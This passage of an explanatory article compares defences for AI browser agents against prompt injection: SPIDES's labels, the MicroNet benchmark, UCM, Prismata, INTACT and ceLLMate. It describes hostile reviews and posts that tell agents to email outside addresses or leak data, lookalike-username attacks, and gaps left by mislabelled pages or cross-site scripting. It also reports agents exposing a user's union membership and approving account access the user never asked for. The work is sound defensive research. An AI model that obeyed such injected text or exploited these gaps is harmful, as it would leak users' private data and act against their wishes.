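The agent's running label starts as trusted and public. SPIDES hides any value that would make this label stricter. If the agent's current readers are *R*ₐ and the value's readers are *R*, SPIDES hides the value unless *R*ₐ is a subset of *R*. It hides untrusted values from an agent whose label is still trusted.

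The agent can ask to see a hidden value, but doing so changes the agent's label. An untrusted value makes the whole label untrusted. A restricted value reduces the readers to *R*ₐ ∩ *R*, those in both sets. If the agent reads a card number that only the user and the shop may see, then an email that only the user and the mail site may see, the only reader left is the user. The label never loosens, because nobody can tell which of the values a model has read influenced its next step.

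Often the agent doesn't need to see the value. It can type a placeholder into a form, and SPIDES fills in the real text. It can also send a placeholder to a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools and get the answer back as another placeholder.

| What the agent is about to do | When SPIDES lets it proceed without asking |
|---|---|
| Read a page | Always |
| Click, submit or open an address on a listed site | Nothing untrusted has influenced the agent or the action |
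| Click, submit or open an address on an unlisted site | Nothing untrusted has influenced it, or the site may read all the data involved |
| Type into a form without submitting it, on any site | Nothing untrusted has influenced it, or the site may read all the data involved |
| Run its own code in a page | Never (SPIDES blocks it) |

SPIDES applies its stricter click rule to listed sites because it assumes that the user has accounts only there. Software can't reliably predict whether a click will open a menu or delete an account. On an unlisted site there should be no account to misuse, so the remaining danger is that data goes to the wrong place.

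These rules explain the result with the recovery email. SPIDES would have let the agent type the address into the profile, since the social network may already read it. But publishing the change took a click on "Save changes", which the rules did not allow once the hostile message had made the agent's label untrusted. This protection relies on SPIDES's assumption that a site does nothing important until the user submits a form. A site that published a profile as the user typed could still expose the address.

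### A price, a review and a saved card

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a page from an earbud shop that is on the user's list. The page shows the price, the latest customer review and the last digits of the user's saved card. The review contains an instruction for the agent to email an outside address.

| Item on the page | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the agent first receives | Effect of revealing it |
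|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, £79 | Trusted | Anyone | The price | None, because it was never hidden |
| Latest review | Untrusted | Anyone | A placeholder | The agent's label becomes untrusted |
| Saved card | Trusted | The user and the shop | A placeholder | The agent's readers shrink to the user and the shop |

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the earbuds if they cost less than £80. The agent reads the price and clicks the purchase button. It has read nothing untrusted, so SPIDES doesn't interrupt. The shop charges the saved card, so the agent doesn't need to see the card details.

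Now suppose the user wants the earbuds only if the latest review is favourable. The quarantined model can judge the review, but a hostile review could have controlled its answer, so the answer comes back hidden. The agent has to reveal it to decide whether to buy, and SPIDES then asks the user before the purchase. The user gets extra requests mainly when the agent's next step depends on text written by a stranger.

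The agent needs approval to type the card's details into a forum if it has revealed both the card and the review, but not if it has revealed only the card, because then no attacker could have influenced the decision. SPIDES allows the unapproved case so that users can send their own data where they like.

SPIDES therefore guards against attackers more than against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that misunderstood a request could still put private data on the wrong site. SPIDES might also miss the agents in the AgentTell study, which revealed a user's union membership by choosing the union's registration option, because it allows a click on a listed site as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the agent.

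### The MicroNet experiment

A fair test has to include harmless tasks that move data between sites, because otherwise a defence that blocked every transfer would seem to have no drawbacks. Zverev and colleagues found no benchmark that combined such tasks with attacks both within and across sites, so they built MicroNet. It has 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. The simulated user trusts 16 of the sites, and the researchers labelled those sites' pages themselves.

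Of the 56 harmless tasks, 22 need data to cross origins. Half of the 56 attacks are meant to leak private data, and the other half are meant to make the agent take an action the user didn't want. The attacker's content appears in users' posts on trusted sites in 29 attacks, in third-party frames in 16, and on the attacker's own sites in 11. In 26 attacks, the harm occurs on the same origin as the attacker's content.

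The researchers compared SPIDES with SOPGuard and with Untrusted Content Masking (UCM). *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, which also hides strangers' content from the agent. When the agent needs information from that content, a quarantined model may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or one of a fixed set of options, so its answer can't contain an instruction to open another site.

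The table gives the lowest and highest averages among five models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5). Each model ran every test five times. Fifty attacks used instructions, and six used false information that the agent relied on to do its task.

| Defence | Instruction attacks that succeeded | False-information attacks that succeeded | All attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
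|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0–97.6% | 40.0–80.0% | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 54.8–77.2% | 30.0–50.0% | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 0% | 43.3–63.3% | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

UCM's overall attack success rate depends heavily on the mix of attacks. UCM stopped every attack that used instructions, but about half of the false-information attacks succeeded. If false-information attacks had made up half of the test instead of six of its 56 attacks, the overall rate would have been roughly 22% to 32%.

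The researchers also built a version of UCM whose quarantined model can return ordinary text that stays hidden from the agent. This version also blocked every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES on every model. SPIDES has the advantage that the agent can reveal a value when it needs to, in exchange for a stricter label.

With the GPT models and Sonnet 5, SPIDES completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks than an agent with no defence. With Opus 5.5 it completed more (67.1% against 58.2%), partly because the provider's safety filters often stopped the undefended agent when it read attachments containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES hid that material from the main model, which avoided some of these refusals. It also cost more to run, at an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

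### What the worst-case attacker does to the figures

Zverev and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls whatever a model produces after reading the attacker's text. In the instruction attacks, once the instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choices with a fixed series of actions that carried out the attack, whether or not the model would have obeyed.

The rates therefore measure whether a defence can contain an agent that an attacker has already taken over, not how often a hostile page would take one over. So SOPGuard's high rate doesn't mean that most real attacks on a browser with SOPGuard would work. An attacker would rarely gain that much control over a model as resistant as Claude Opus 5.

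The assumption suits SPIDES's main claim, that its protection doesn't depend on the model. It is less informative about SOPGuard, which is designed only to stop unapproved transfers between origins. Half of the attacks were meant to cause an unwanted action instead of a leak, and SOPGuard has no general rule against such actions.

For the six false-information attacks, the researchers left the models' own answers in place because they couldn't know in advance what the agent would ask the quarantined model. UCM failed on these attacks when false information actually misled a model. SPIDES's 0% in that column also measures real models' behaviour, over 30 runs per model, although its rules should give the same result against a stronger attacker.

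The evaluation also assumed that users would reject malicious requests. The simulated user refused every approval request that the attacker had influenced, but real users are less reliable. If they wrongly approved one in ten, about a tenth of the attacks that led to a single request would succeed, and the overall attack success rate would no longer be zero. On ordinary tasks without an attacker, SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

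To compare the defences on equal terms, the researchers also required each one to ask the user for permission often enough to match SPIDES's guarantees. When the user would answer at most eight requests, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model. For people who insist on this level of protection, SPIDES seems to be the least annoying of the three.

### The list and the labels

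SPIDES still starts from an origin allowlist, but uses it to determine whose labels to accept. If the user leaves out a site where they have an account, SPIDES treats the private data there as public and lets an agent click more freely. If the user adds a dishonest site, its operator can label hostile text as trusted. Someone who bought an abandoned domain still on the list could do the same. The reader labels are also small destination lists, which operators would have to keep up to date.

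An honest operator can also make mistakes. If a listed shop adds a comment box and forgets to label it, SPIDES will by default treat every comment as trusted. Nikolić and colleagues tested this kind of mistake in UCM by treating one hostile element on a GitLab page as trusted. Attack success rose from 0% to 6%, still below the 17% for an agent with no defence. In SPIDES, the same mistake would also leave the agent's running label trusted, so the later checks would not stop a hijacked agent.

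The amount of work the labels require is disputed. Zverev and colleagues compare them to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. Unlike UCM, SPIDES also needs labels for private data and who may read it.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, objects that operators can't label everything, because outside companies' scripts add content while the page is running. On 1,270 real webpages, the browser's standard record attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. The same problem affects Chrome's rule for hiding unrelated frames, since an advertiser's script can write text directly into the page. Iqbal also notes that sites have been slow to adopt even established protections such as Content Security Policy.

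His own system, INTACT, records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past its planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. However, INTACT trusts what the site's own server sends, so a hostile review stored by a shop would apparently count as the shop's content.

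Cross-site scripting is outside SPIDES's scope. The labels are part of the page, so an attacker's script running there, or a compromised script from a supplier, could mark its own text as trusted or make a private address public. Zverev and colleagues argue that these flaws have their own defences. Excluding them is reasonable for a research design, but such flaws were central to ShadowPrompt and the similar attacks on Comet and Atlas. A hostile browser extension with access to the page could presumably change the labels too.

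### Other ways to set finer limits

Several other designs also work below the level of an origin, but they label different things and leave different gaps.

| Design | What it labels | Who provides the labels | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDES | Page elements, by source and permitted readers | Site operators | The agent's actions, based on what it has read | Wrong labels and the agent's own mistakes |
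| UCM | Untrusted page elements | Site operators or a model | What the agent can read | Leaks of private data and false answers |
| Prismata | Page elements, by who wrote them and whether the task needs them | A model | What the agent can read and which controls it can use | Attacks that stay within the task |
| ceLLMate | The requests a website accepts | Site operators or other trusted parties | Which requests the browser sends | Misuse of permitted requests |

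UCM's weakness against false answers can have serious effects. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a colleague to a software project. An attacker who has registered a similar username could get the quarantined model to answer "yes" when the agent asks whether this is the right person. The answer has the correct form, so UCM passes it on, and the agent gives the attacker access. The designers suggest requiring separate confirmation for sensitive actions and using UCM with an allowlist of trusted domains, a starting point much like that of SPIDES.

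*Prismata* requires nothing from site operators. A model uses a page's structure to work out who wrote each part, starting with the outer sections and moving inwards. From a heading such as "Reviews", it can recognise that strangers' text follows and set the limits for that section before reading the text. In a sample of about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from real sites, only about 0.1% both lacked an earlier clue of this kind and could have influenced the labelling of a control.

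Prismata also disables controls that the task doesn't need. In tests with three kinds of hostile pop-up, it reduced average attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%, while success on harmless tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Prismata has no equivalent of SPIDES's reader labels. If the user asked the agent to update their profile, Prismata would have to leave the "Save changes" button enabled, and a hostile message that the agent had to read for the task might still influence what it saved.

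*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) controls the requests that the browser sends to websites, rather than the page itself. A click can mean almost anything, but the request it produces usually has a definite purpose, such as placing an order. A site's operator publishes an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to actions, and the operator or another trusted party writes policies for those actions. A model that reads only the user's task and the policies picks the ones the task needs, and the user confirms them. The browser then blocks any other action listed in the sitemap, as well as requests to unrelated sites.

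The researchers tested ceLLMate with scripts that simulated a fully hijacked agent carrying out 12 attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. ceLLMate blocked all 12. But the user's tasks were only to comment on an issue or upvote it, so every attack needed an action outside the task. In a separate test, three models chose the right set of policies for at least 94% of tasks in every category. They were less reliable when they also had to extract details such as price limits, succeeding on 81% to 97% of the shopping tasks that required this.

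ceLLMate doesn't check what influenced a permitted request. An agent that may comment on an issue could post private data in the comment. SPIDES would ask the user first if the agent had read something hostile. On the other hand, SPIDES has no rule about amounts, so an agent that misread a request for one pair of earbuds could order ten without being stopped. A ceLLMate policy could limit the total, and another could limit the number of orders so that the agent couldn't get around the first by ordering twice.

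The service that receives a request can also check it. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) found that browser agents approved account access that the user's task never mentioned, and that the service stopped them by checking requests against the task.
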